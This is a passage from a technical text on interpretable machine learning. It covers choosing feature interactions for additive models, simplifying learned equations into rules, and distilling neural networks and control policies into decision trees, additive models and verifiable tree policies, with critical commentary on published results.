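FAST finds only pairs of interacting features. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, an April 2026 preprint, presents TabDistill, which also looks for interactions among three or more features. TabDistill gives the labelled dataset to a tabular foundation model, then hides different sets of features in each row and records how the prediction changes. SPEX, an attribution method, fits a short formula to these changes, assuming that a few feature combinations account for most of them. TabDistill counts how often each combination appears across the rows and passes the most frequent ones to an additive model, which learns their shapes from the true labels. Because the additive model isn't trained on the foundation model's predictions, the foundation model's mistakes can do harm only through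 a poor choice of terms. A direct control is the same additive model with pairs chosen by FAST.

The preprint tests this on 79 datasets, 35 for regression and 44 for classification, all with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten features. It ranks nine ways of choosing between one and eight interactions: TabDistill, six variants of it with other attribution scores, FAST, and RuleFit, which takes rules from a random forest and here ranks them by how many cases they cover. The average ranks were as follows (lower is better):

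| Measure | TabDistill | FAST | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression error, all settings | 3.52 | 4.64 | 5.16 |
| Regression error, one interaction | 1.82 | 3.56 | 6.71 |
| Regression error, eight interactions | 4.23 | 4.91 | 4.71 |
| Classification F1, all settings | 3.05 | 3.81 | 4.31 |

TabDistill does best when the additive model can include only one interaction, and its lead shrinks as more are allowed. FAST ranked better than TabDistill on AUC with five and six interactions.

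Ranks exaggerate small differences, especially when variants of one method are ranked separately. When all seven versions of TabDistill choose the same term and perform slightly better than FAST, FAST drops to eighth place. The one case study with absolute errors suggests that the margins may be small. For the prices of 1,538 used Fiat 500s, the average error was 536.1 with ten interactions from TabDistill, 540.0 with ten from FAST and 545.9 with ten from RuleFit, so TabDistill's advantage over FAST was 0.7%. RuleFit was also a weak baseline here, since five of its ten interactions were the same combination of vehicle model, age and mileage.

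The evidence on stability favours TabDistill more clearly. The preprint compares the eight interactions each method chose from 200 or 400 samples with those the same method chose from 500. With 200 samples, the overlap was 82% for TabDistill, 55% for FAST and 50% for RuleFit. With 400, it was 75%, 60% and 51%. An analyst who wants to show the chosen interactions to colleagues needs this consistency, but consistent choices can still be wrong, because a method can choose the same spurious interaction every time.

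Nobody has shown that these results extend to large tables. According to the preprint, the attribution step takes a lot of computation on such tables. TabDistill can also pass on any spurious patterns the foundation model has learned.

### When added terms end transparency

Lou and colleagues argue that an additive model with pairwise interactions is still readable because a person can view each interaction as a heatmap. Each heatmap is readable on its own, but nobody can keep 1,000 of them in mind. Interactions between three features are even harder to read because each needs a separate heatmap for every value of the third feature.

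In the Fiat model, ten interactions are enough to cause this problem. TabDistill's ten consist of five pairs, four combinations of three features, and one of four features (model, age, latitude and longitude). Eight of them involve the vehicle model, so to find out how the price of a sport version differs from that of an ordinary one, a reader has to combine one curve with eight interaction terms, several of which depend on where the seller lives.

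The number of terms that share a feature is therefore a better guide than the total number of terms. A person should be able to work out, without a computer, how changing one feature changes the prediction. This is easy for an additive model with 30 curves and five pairs that have no features in common, because no feature appears in more than two terms. It probably can't be done for the Fiat model, which improves on a model with only pairs by less than 1%.

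### Adding experts for the cases left over

A new term in an additive model can affect every prediction. One can also add whole models, each responsible for some of the cases. A rule list already works this way, because each rule decides only the cases that earlier rules left undecided. *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) does the same for images, with a trained network as the teacher.

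The "route, interpret, repeat" method first translates each image into *concepts*, which are attributes such as grey legs or a solid belly pattern, estimated from the network's internal activity. A selector then sends each image to a readable expert or leaves it in the remainder. The expert consists of logical rules over the concepts, fitted to the network's outputs on the images it receives. Retraining the network's last layers produces a new network for the remainder, and the next expert is fitted to that network's outputs. The process stops when the experts cover at least 90% of images or the latest network's accuracy falls below 70%.

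Across seven combinations of dataset and network, between three and six experts covered 90% to 98% of the test images. Their scores on those images (accuracy for photographs, AUC for medical images) were 0.01 to 0.04 below the original network's score on all images. This comparison understates the gap because the experts get the easier images.

The remaining images go to the last network in the chain, which is opaque. Ghosh and colleagues report that the original network also does badly on these hard images, but their figures do not always support this. On AWA2, a set of animal photographs, with a vision transformer as the original network, the experts handled 94% of images and were right on 97% of those. Adding the last network reduced overall accuracy to 94%, which implies that it was right on only about half of the remaining images. The original network was right on 99% of all images,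 so it was wrong on at most about a sixth of the remaining ones. It would have been better to send those images back to the original network.

A new expert leaves the earlier experts and selectors unchanged, so images that they already handle keep both their predictions and their explanations. Adding a term to an additive model does not guarantee this. But the selectors are neural networks, so a reader can follow the rule that classified a bird but not the decision to use that expert. The reader also has to trust a neural network's prediction that the bird's legs are grey.

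### Using a language model only during training

Text is difficult for linear models because most phrases are rare. In one set of financial news sentences, 91% of three-word phrases occur only once in the training data, which is too little to learn a separate weight for each. *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2022) uses a language model to share information between similar phrases. Its linear method is called Aug-GAM, renamed Aug-Linear in the 2023 journal version.

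A language model can turn a phrase $x_i$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x_i)$, called an embedding, and phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. Aug-GAM embeds each phrase of a sentence separately, adds up the embeddings, and learns a single weight vector $w$:

$$\text{score}=\beta+w^{\top}\sum_i\phi(x_i)=\beta+\sum_i w^{\top}\phi(x_i)$$

The right-hand side makes the model readable because each phrase contributes one fixed number, $w^{\top}\phi(x_i)$, which a program can calculate in advance and store in a dictionary. To classify a sentence, the program looks up the sentence's phrases and adds their numbers. Embedding the whole sentence at once would probably be more accurate, but the effects of the phrases would no longer be separate.

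| Dataset | Best readable baseline | Aug-GAM | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 86.4 | 92.8 | 98.0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 78.7 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| SST2 reviews | 83.4 | 86.9 | 92.4 |
| Emotion in tweets | 89.2 | 89.5 | 93.6 |

The figures are accuracies in per cent. BERT, a small language model from 2018, is both the source of the embeddings and the opaque model used for comparison. Singh and colleagues first fine-tuned it on each dataset's labels, and embeddings from models without this step did considerably worse. The gain therefore comes from BERT's training on the same task as well as its general knowledge of the language.

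The phrase scores also look sensible. For film reviews, their rank correlation with people's ratings of the same phrases was 0.63, compared with 0.39 for a linear model that learned a separate weight for each phrase. But the dictionary can hold more than 100,000 phrases, too many to read in full, so users can see how the model handles a single sentence but can only search the model as a whole. The dictionary also has no entries for phrases absent from the training data. Users must either ignore those phrases or run the language model again, which loses some of the intended simplicity.

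Aug-Tree applies the same idea to decision trees. When the ordinary algorithm would split on a phrase such as "not good", Aug-Tree uses GPT-3 to generate 100 similar phrases and discards any that make the split worse. The split then depends on whether the text contains any phrase on the list, which makes each test longer but doesn't change the tree's depth. When three doctoral students rated how well the added phrases matched the originals, the scores were between 4.2 and 4.6 out of 5, compared with 1.3 for random pairings. Accuracy improved slightly on some datasets and substantially on others, though the trees remained less accurate than the linear models.

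Singh and colleagues also tried routing the half of the sentences on which Aug-GAM was most confident to Aug-GAM, and the rest to BERT. Accuracy was on average only about half a percentage point lower than with BERT alone. Unlike the selectors of Ghosh and colleagues, this routing rule is readable, because it depends only on the linear model's score.

### Turning an equation into a rule

Shortening a transparent model raises the same question of what survives. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, start from a learned equation that multiplies features raised to fitted powers:

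$$z(x)=\alpha\prod_{j}x_j^{\beta_j}\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad\log|z(x)|=\log|\alpha|+\sum_j\beta_j\log x_j$$

On the logarithmic scale this is a linear model with the exponents $\beta_j$ as its weights. For one set of loans it has 42 features, which makes it fully visible and almost useless as an explanation. They shorten it in four ways:

- The *pruned equation* keeps only the features with the largest exponents.
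- The *directional rule* also replaces every remaining exponent with +1 or −1, so that only the direction of each effect survives.
- The *scorecard* replaces each remaining feature with a yes/no condition, such as "total payment below the median", worth between one and five points.
- The *tally* gives every condition one point.

If pruning drops features whose absolute exponents add up to $B$, no case's log-score can change by more than $LB$, where $L$ is the largest possible absolute value of $\log x_j$. The features are scaled to lie between 0.01 and 10.01, so $L$ is about 4.6, and dropping exponents that total 0.1 changes a log-score by at most 0.46. This bound justifies dropping the smallest exponents first, but it does not guarantee that the ranking of applicants stays the same.

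They tested every version as a classifier on four financial datasets and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking scores roughly the share of positive cases, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Dataset | Positive share | Full | Pruned | Directional | Scorecard | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 0.101 | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.642 | 0.329 | 0.300 |
| Fraudecom | 0.094 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.639 | 0.333 | 0.291 |
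| Default | 0.221 | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.303 | 0.334 |
| Creditcard | 0.002 | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.621 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

Pruning hardly reduced performance, even on the Loan dataset, where it left only six or seven of the 42 features. Using yes/no conditions reduced performance a great deal, but Lumadjeng and colleagues always split at the median, and a scorecard with well-chosen cut-offs might do much better.

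Their most useful result is a way to predict, before anyone builds the directional rule, how closely its ranking of cases will agree with the full equation's. Let $d$ hold the signs of the retained exponents, with zeros for dropped features, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the logged features in the training data. Two log-scores with weights $a$ and $b$ then have the covariance $\langle a,b\rangle=\sum_{j,k}a_j\,b_k\,\Sigma_{jk}$. The correlation $\rho$ between the full equation's log-score and the rule's, and the rank agreement $\tau$ that follows from it, are

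$$\rho=\frac{\langle\beta,d\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle\beta,\beta\rangle\,\langle d,d\rangle}}\qquad\qquad\tau=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(\rho)$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With two uncorrelated features of equal variance and exponents of 3 and 1, $\rho$ is $4/\sqrt{20}\approx0.89$ and $\tau$ is about 0.70. If the exponents were equal, both would be 1, because the rule would discard nothing. The formula for $\rho$ always holds on the data used to compute $\Sigma$, but converting $\rho$ to $\tau$ assumes that the logged features have a bell-shaped or similar *elliptical* distribution.

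| Dataset | Predicted agreement | Observed agreement | Average error per fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 0.578 | 0.568 | 0.024 |
| Default | 0.731 | 0.744 | 0.019 |
| Creditcard | 0.614 | 0.614 | 0.008 |
| Fraudecom | 0.759 | 0.831 | 0.236 |

Each row averages five fits. On Loan, Default and Creditcard, the prediction was within 0.039 of the observed agreement in all 15 fits, although that agreement ranged from 0.25 to 0.83. The prediction failed on Fraudecom, where the two dominant features are small whole-number counts and many cases have tied scores. In one Fraudecom fit, $\rho$ was 0.973, which implies an agreement of about 0.85, but the observed agreement was 0.44. In three others, the prediction was too low. An analyst can check for ties before relying on the formula.

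The formula predicts fidelity, not accuracy, and on these datasets low fidelity did not always mean low accuracy. On Default, the directional rule's agreement with the equation was only 0.744, yet the rule classified just as well. A bank could adopt it as a replacement, but should not give it to customers as an account of how the full equation ranked them. Customers also could not reproduce the rule's calculation from its wording. Lumadjeng and colleagues present the rule as "predict default when total interest received is high, total payment is low" and so on, but the classifier they tested multiplies and divides the actual values and compares the result with a threshold.

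Simplification can also give a negligible feature too much weight. In one Fraudecom equation, the number of accounts sharing an internet address has an exponent of 0.56, while an indicator for the customer's sex has an exponent of 0.01 and so almost no influence. The directional rule weights the two equally. The scorecard gives every condition at least one point, so the sex indicator gets a point even though it would otherwise round to zero. The tally flags a transaction as fraud only if all four of its conditions hold, including that the sex indicator equals 1, so it can never flag customers with the other value.

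## Distilling a network into a tree, rules or an additive model by querying it

If a bank's current model is a neural network, its analyst has no readable model to enlarge or shorten, but can still distil the network into one. Distillation needs only the network's outputs, so it works with any teacher model. It is also easy to do badly without noticing, because even a poor student model will agree with the teacher on the obvious cases.

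### The procedure

The work has five steps:

1. Choose the query set.
2. Record the teacher's labels or its probabilities.
3. Fit the student.
4. Limit the student's size.
5. Compare it with the teacher on fresh inputs.

A network's outputs on its training data can be a poor guide to what it does elsewhere, even though that data is the obvious set to query. Armstrong and Gilad-Bachrach (2021), in *Robust Model Compression Using Deep Hypotheses*, report an extreme case. Their network for identifying species of iris had overfitted so badly that it was right on only 37% of new flowers. A tree of depth four, trained on the network's labels for the training flowers, was right on 92%. The tree would be a fine replacement for the network but is worthless as an explanation of it, because the 55-point gap in accuracy means the two disagreed on at least 55% of new flowers.

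Fresh, unlabelled, real inputs are better for querying the network than generated ones. If there are too few, the analyst can generate more, but drawing each feature separately produces impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old applicant with thirty years in the same job, and the tree will use some of its leaves to reproduce how the network treats them. When this happens, the tree matches the network on generated inputs but does noticeably worse on real ones.

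In the second step, the tree can learn from the teacher's final answers or from its probabilities, which carry more information. When Armstrong and Gilad-Bachrach used random forests as teachers, trees trained on the forests' labels scored within two points of trees trained on the true labels on all five of their datasets. Their own method uses the probabilities. For each training input, it lets the tree choose any class to which the teacher assigns a probability of at least $d$, with $d$ set to the value that works best on validation data. On a dataset of skin diseases, this raised the tree's accuracy from 82% to 91%. On a dataset of heart rhythms, accuracy rose from 8% to 55%, but the comparison is weak because the tree trained directly on the true labels reached only 9%. Probabilities from a bad teacher can do harm, though. On the irises, the overfitted network's probabilities gave a slightly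 worse tree than its labels did.

Greedy algorithms such as CART are the usual choice for the third step, and there is a theoretical reason to accept them. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) shows that learning a decision tree is computationally hard in general, even with the ability to query the target function. The paper also gives a polynomial-time algorithm, but it needs access to the network's internals and works only if the network represents the tree's branches in a suitably simple way.

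A useful check is to measure the student's fidelity on both the query set and inputs it has never seen. If fidelity is high on the query set but low on the unseen inputs, the student has overfitted and needs more queries. If both are low, more queries are unlikely to help, because the student is too small, of the wrong kind, or badly fitted.

The analyst should limit the student's size to what the reader can follow, then fit students at several sizes up to that limit. If fidelity is still rising slowly at the largest size, she has probably chosen the wrong kind of student.

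The final comparison needs inputs like those the student will receive in use, and two baselines for its fidelity. The first baseline always gives the teacher's most common answer. If the network rejects 80% of applicants, a tree that rejects everyone has a fidelity of 80%. The second is the direct control, trained on the true labels. Its fidelity shows how much of the agreement comes from both models having learned the same task.

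### What a tree pays for a diagonal line

Suppose a teacher network outputs yes when $x_1+x_2$ exceeds 1, and both inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The boundary between yes and no is a diagonal of the unit square, but an ordinary decision tree can split the square only parallel to its sides. One such tree divides the square into $k$ vertical strips of equal width and splits each strip at its own threshold on $x_2$, so it has $2k$ leaves.

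Within a strip, the diagonal falls by $1/k$, and the best threshold crosses it halfway. The tree and the teacher then disagree on two small triangles, one on each side of the crossing. Each triangle has a base and a height of $1/(2k)$, so together they cover $1/(4k^2)$ of the square. Adding up the $k$ strips gives

$$\text{fidelity}=1-k\cdot\frac{1}{4k^2}=1-\frac{1}{4k}.$$

| Strips | Leaves | Fidelity |
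|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 75% |
| 2 | 4 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 95% |
| 25 | 50 | 99% |

Halving the tree's disagreement with the teacher always takes twice as many leaves. An additive model with a threshold matches the teacher everywhere. Its two curves are the straight lines $x_1$ and $x_2$, and it outputs yes when their sum exceeds 1. With a third input and a threshold of 1.5, the same kind of tree needs roughly 1,000 leaves for 99% fidelity, while the additive model needs one more straight line.

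Trees match some other teachers better than additive models do. If the teacher outputs yes when exactly one of the two inputs is above 0.5, a tree with four leaves matches it everywhere, while no additive model with a threshold can agree with it on more than 75% of inputs. How large a student must be to match its teacher closely therefore depends on whether the student's form suits the teacher. An analyst who keeps adding leaves for small gains in fidelity should try an additive student before accepting a tree too large to read.

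### TREPAN

Ordinary tree-growing runs out of data quickly. If each split divides the cases in half, 1,000 training examples leave about 16 for each branch after six splits, which is too few to choose the next test reliably. A teacher removes this limit because it can label new inputs for whichever branch needs them. TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's algorithm from 1996, works as follows:

1. Label the training examples with the network, and start with a single leaf.
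2. Pick the leaf with the most fidelity to gain, which is the one with the largest value of (share of inputs that reach it) × (1 − fidelity there).
3. Gather at least 1,000 inputs that pass all the tests on the way to that leaf. If the training data have too few, generate the rest and have the network label them.
4. Find the best test on a single feature, then try to improve it by adding conditions.
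5. Query the network in each new leaf to decide whether it is finished. A leaf is finished if, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of the inputs there get the same label.
6. Repeat until every leaf is finished or the tree has 15 tests.

Under the second rule, a leaf that receives 10% of inputs and has 50% fidelity (0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05) comes before one that receives 40% and has 90% fidelity (0.4 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.04).

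The fourth step can produce *m-of-n* tests, which require at least $m$ of $n$ conditions to hold. A bank's tree might check for at least two of these three conditions: a missed payment, a recent house move, and less than a year in the job. Such a test replaces several splits, though it is harder to read than a single condition.

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard tree algorithm, which they trained on the true labels:

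| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in C4.5 tree | Tests in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting records | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

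The extracted trees were more accurate on all four tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on all but promoters. Imitation often failed to help in the later experiments, but those students learned mainly from a teacher's labels for the original training inputs, whereas TREPAN also gets labels for new inputs. The gain was largest for heart disease, with only 303 patients, and smallest for protein coding, with 20,000 examples. On protein coding, the main benefit was a smaller tree. The m-of-n tests make TREPAN's trees look smaller than they are, but even counting every condition separately, its tree has 36 conditions and C4.5's has 155. On the other three tasks, TREPAN's trees have more conditions than C4.5's.

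Craven and Shavlik do not report the fidelity of the C4.5 trees, but the accuracies for heart disease give an upper limit. The network was 13.5 percentage points more accurate than the C4.5 tree, so the two agreed on at most 86.5% of patients. TREPAN's fidelity of 94.1% is therefore higher than that of the C4.5 tree, which learned the task without the network.

TREPAN's weak point is the inputs it generates to query the network. It draws each feature from its own distribution, constrained only by the tests on the path to the leaf, so it ignores how features depend on each other. Some of its splits may therefore describe how the network treats combinations of values that no patient could have.

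### Sampling inputs inside a leaf

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) generates more realistic inputs. The algorithm first models the training data as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. Features are independent within a cluster, but the clusters differ, so patients in one cluster can be both older and higher in cholesterol than patients in another. To split a leaf, the algorithm draws new inputs that satisfy the leaf's conditions, has the teacher label them, and chooses the split that best separates the labels.

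An older method, born-again trees, draws from the whole distribution and discards inputs that miss the leaf. If one input in 1,000 reaches the leaf, it discards about 999 of every 1,000 draws. Bastani and colleagues cut each bell curve off at the leaf's boundaries and sample from what remains, so every draw reaches the leaf. They prove that, with enough samples per leaf, the result approaches the tree that the greedy method would grow from unlimited queries, which also makes its structure more repeatable. The proof does not guarantee that this tree closely matches the teacher, and on the unit square it would still be a staircase.

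Their trees had higher fidelity than those from CART, which generates no new inputs, on all twelve combinations of task and teacher they tested. With a random forest as the teacher, their trees' F1 score against the teacher's labels was 0.970 for skin diseases, compared with 0.967 for CART. For prostate cancer, a dataset of only 97 patients, the scores were 0.900 and 0.818. On mountain car, a simple control task, their trees chose the teacher's action in 81.3% of test states and CART's in 78.6%.

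Their main example is a random forest that predicts the risk of diabetes from 384 features. The forest was a poor classifier, with an F1 score of 0.24 against the true outcomes, but the tree was meant to explain the forest. One branch of the tree covers patients over 50 with high cholesterol, and marks them as low risk if they have had one of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on how to avoid diabetes. If so, using the forest to decide who needs preventive care would take it away from people who benefit from it. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the forest itself contained the pattern. Anyone using a student as an explanation should make this check before attributing a pattern to the teacher.

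They also tested how well 46 graduate students in machine learning could use the tree, which had 31 nodes (15 tests and 16 leaves), and a shorter rule list for the same forest. Answers about the tree were more accurate overall. When asked which parts of the model mattered for patients on arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the rule list. Each rule in a list applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, and readers lose track of that. Readers without this training might find both formats harder.

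### Soft decision trees

Single-feature tests are useless on images. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, let every test look at the whole input. At node $i$, the tree sends input $x$ to the right with probability

$$p_i(x)=\sigma\big(\beta\,(x\cdot w_i+b_i)\big),$$

where $w_i$ holds one weight per pixel, $b_i$ is a constant, $\beta$ sets how sharp the choice is, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities. Because small changes to the weights make small changes to the output, training can adjust all the tests together instead of choosing them greedily one at a time. It needs some help, since nodes tend to get stuck sending everything the same way, so Frosst and Hinton add a penalty for uneven splits and weaken it further down the tree. For a prediction, they use only the leaf that the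 input is most likely to reach.

The training targets combined the true labels with the teacher's probabilities:

| Dataset | Depth | Trained on true labels | Distilled | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect 4 positions | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Printed letters | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

Distillation closed about half of the accuracy gap between the tree and the teacher on MNIST, but only a sixth of it on letters. Frosst and Hinton meant the tree to replace the network, so accuracy is the right score. They don't report fidelity, which is how often the tree and the network agree, but the accuracies put bounds on it. Fidelity must be between 96.0% and 97.6% on the MNIST test digits. On letters it must be between 76.9% and 85.1%, so the tree would describe its teachers poorly there.

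When the inputs are images, a reader can display each test's weights as a picture. In a tree of depth four, one node had to separate 3s from 8s, and its picture showed the two areas where extra ink would turn a 3 into an 8. In a tree of depth eight, each decision involves eight such pictures, and the whole tree has 255, with about 200,000 weights in total. People can therefore inspect individual decisions but can't realistically read the whole model. For data without a spatial layout, they would see only lists of weights.

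### Additive students

An additive student avoids the staircase problem. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, fit the curves $h_j$ by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(T(x_i)-h_0-\sum_j h_j(x_{ij})\Big)^2,$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ in case $i$. For classifiers, $T(x_i)$ is the network's log-odds, since effects that add up on that scale could look like interactions in the probabilities.

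Tan and colleagues built one version of the student from smooth curves called splines and another from small trees, and the two performed about equally well. They compared these students with ready-made explanations of the same networks, which had two hidden layers of 512 units. One of these was *partial dependence*, which sets a feature to a chosen value for every case and averages the network's outputs. Another was SHAP, an attribution method that divides each prediction among the features, and which Tan and colleagues turned into a curve for each feature. The table gives the typical difference between the explanation and the network (the root-mean-square error), so lower is better:

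| Dataset | Spline student | Partial dependence | SHAP curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan scores | 1.71 | 3.85 | 4.83 |
| Magic | 1.75 | 3.17 | 2.15 |
| Bikeshare | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Pneumonia | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| FICO credit | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The student matched the network best on all five datasets, but this did not always make it more accurate. On the pneumonia data, its error in matching the network was a quarter smaller than that of the SHAP curves, but its AUC was slightly lower (82.1% versus 82.3%).

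An error of 0.35 in log-odds would turn a probability of 0.50 into 0.59, which may be tolerable. An error of 1.75, the typical figure on Magic, would turn it into 0.85. Such errors could matter less if most of them occur where the network is already nearly certain, but a single average doesn't show where they occur. The errors probably come from interactions between features, so adding a few pairwise terms should help.

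Tan and colleagues also tested whether the curves reveal a known property of the teacher. They trained a network on medical data in which measurements such as breathing rate had been replaced with a few broad ranges, then fitted a student using only the original measurements as inputs. The student's curves had steps close to the edges of the ranges, so they reflected the teacher's use of ranges even though the student's inputs did not contain them.

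Someone who has already computed partial dependence curves may not need to fit a student. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) add up the curves of an existing explanation, fitting only a constant, and measure how well the sum reproduces the model on new data. They prove that partial dependence gives the best possible additive approximation when the features are independent. This no longer holds when features are dependent, and SHAP curves did best across their 13 real datasets. An analyst can run this test in minutes. If fitting a weight for each curve improves the match on held-out data, the features depend on each other and fitting a student is probably worthwhile.

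### Imitating a controller

A student that controls something can end up in situations its teacher never met, as in Bewley's example of the driving program, which makes it harder to train and to score. Suppose a student copies a game-playing network and makes a mistake on 1% of moves. If the mistakes were independent, it would have only an 8% chance of finishing a 250-move game without one. But after the first mistake, the student may be in a position unlike any in the query set, so another mistake becomes more likely and the errors build up.

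The standard remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, trains a first student on situations from the teacher's games and then lets the student play. For each situation the student reaches, the teacher provides the action it would have taken. DAgger adds these examples to the data, trains a new student, and repeats.

DAgger treats all disagreements between student and teacher alike. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use a corridor example to show how this can favour a student that earns no reward. The teacher walks left and, just before the end, steps down to collect a reward of $T$. One student always walks left, so it disagrees with the teacher only at the step down and never collects the reward. Another always walks right, disagrees almost everywhere, and collects a slightly smaller reward at the other end. With $T=300$, the first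 student matches the teacher on 99.7% of steps and scores 0, while the second matches it on 0.3% and scores more than 299.

VIPER, their algorithm, therefore weights each situation by what a mistake there could cost. Networks trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with rewards, often estimate a value $Q(s,a)$ for every action $a$ in situation $s$. This is the total future reward from taking that action and then playing as the teacher would. The weight is

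$$w(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a),$$

assuming that the teacher picks the action with the highest value. If three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and 9.8, the weight is 0.2, and it hardly matters what the student does. If they are worth 10, 9 and −50, the weight is 60. In each round, VIPER collects situations from the latest tree's own games, adds them to the earlier ones, draws a training set in which the second situation is 300 times as likely to appear as the first, and fits a tree with CART. It returns the best tree from all the rounds. For teachers that give only probabilities of actions, it uses the logarithm of the probability in place of $Q$.

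In the video game Pong, with positions and speeds as inputs instead of pixels, the maximum score is 21. The smallest trees that reached a given score had these numbers of nodes:

| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Gaining the last point of score made VIPER's tree six times as large. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not give the best possible trade-off between size and performance. A tree with three nodes was enough to balance a pole on a cart, but the tree for a simulated running robot, whose movements vary continuously, needed 9,757 nodes and scored slightly less than the network it was trained to imitate (4,014 compared with 4,189). Bastani and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a student can fall short of its teacher, but the proof requires a kind of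 training loss that trees do not have, so it does not cover VIPER.

### What the trees made provable

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a program can check them. A tree divides the possible situations into boxes and assigns one action to each, so questions about its behaviour become linear inequalities that standard solvers can handle. They proved three kinds of property of these trees.

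The first was robustness, meaning how far the inputs can shift before the action changes. For the Pong tree, they computed the exact distance at five situations in under three seconds each. On a separately trained network, a leading tool for checking networks took 12 seconds to 11 minutes for four of the same situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that a tree with 31 nodes never loses a simplified version of Pong with one paddle and a wall. The tree had a perfect score in 50 test games, but the solver found a game it loses. The ball starts near the edge of the screen, and the paddle swings back and forth and misses it. The original network did not lose from that position, so distillation had introduced the fault. Because the tree was readable, they could find the bad action and add one test at the top to override it. The solver then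 proved that the corrected tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked.

The proofs for the pole and cart are weaker. One shows that the pole stays up for the first ten time steps, using a linear approximation of the physics. The other shows that the system returns to rest from any starting point in a small region, also under an approximation. Neither the network nor the tree copied from it had this second property, so Bastani and colleagues had a tree copy a controller from classical control theory instead. All of these proofs are about the tree, so they would hold even if the tree disagreed with its network, and they don't establish anything about the network.

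### A tree for a power grid

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, used a simpler method on a more realistic problem. They trained a decision tree to imitate a network that relieves overloaded lines in a simulated 14-substation grid by choosing among 219 switching actions. They queried the network only in situations where at least one line was above 85% of its limit, and recorded three actions for each, sampled from the network's probabilities, so the same situation could appear with contradictory labels. They capped the tree at 100 leaves, and it grew to a depth of 18.

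Dmitruka and Freivalds found that the tree chose the network's top action in 78.3% of test states, and that agreement rose to 99.9% when a match anywhere in the top three counted. The network relies heavily on two of the 219 actions, and a single branch near the top of the tree covers 89.6% of the samples and predicts one of those two actions. A student that always chose that action might do nearly as well, but they do not report this baseline. They also do not describe collecting states from the tree's own runs, as VIPER does, so agreement could be lower in the states the tree reaches when it acts.

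The tree controlled the grid better than the network it was distilled from. In 100 simulated three-week periods, the tree kept the grid running to the end in 59, the network in 37, and a controller that did nothing in 3. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network had not finished learning and sometimes picked poor actions at random, whereas the tree always takes its top-ranked action. Running the network with its top-ranked action every time would have tested this explanation, and might have achieved much of the improvement without a tree.

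The success makes the tree less useful as an explanation. The network depends mostly on how heavily loaded the lines are, while the tree depends mostly on how the substations are currently connected. Engineers who read the tree to learn what the network responds to would get the wrong answer. They would also have to monitor the tree itself, because in one run it briefly pushed a line more than 20% over its limit.

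An engineer can audit the grid tree's individual decisions but could hardly hold the whole tree in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out the same limit in VIPER trees, where one can always list the rules behind an action but people cannot carry out a deep tree's computation themselves. In the grid tree, each decision takes at most 18 tests, though a balanced tree with 100 leaves would need a depth of only seven. Most of the important tests are concrete questions, such as which busbar an element is connected to. But the whole tree has 99 tests, more than six times as many as the tree in the user study with 46 students. Since two actions account for so much of the network's behaviour, a tree with ten leaves might keep the grid running almost as long, and fitting one would take very little extra work.

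## Replacing parts of a network with formulas, programs or sparse circuits

Trees and additive students learn only from the teacher's outputs. An analyst who can see inside the teacher can instead copy its internal steps one at a time and put each copy into the network in place of the original.

Suppose the bank's network first calculates something close to the ratio of monthly instalment to monthly income, then approves the loan if the ratio is below 0.35. If most past applicants wanted loans of a similar size, a student model that checks only income could match nearly all the network's decisions. A formula for the internal ratio is tested more strictly, because it has to match a number for every applicant instead of a yes or no. The analyst can also swap the formula into the network and run the remaining layers on its output. If the decisions change, she knows which step is at fault.

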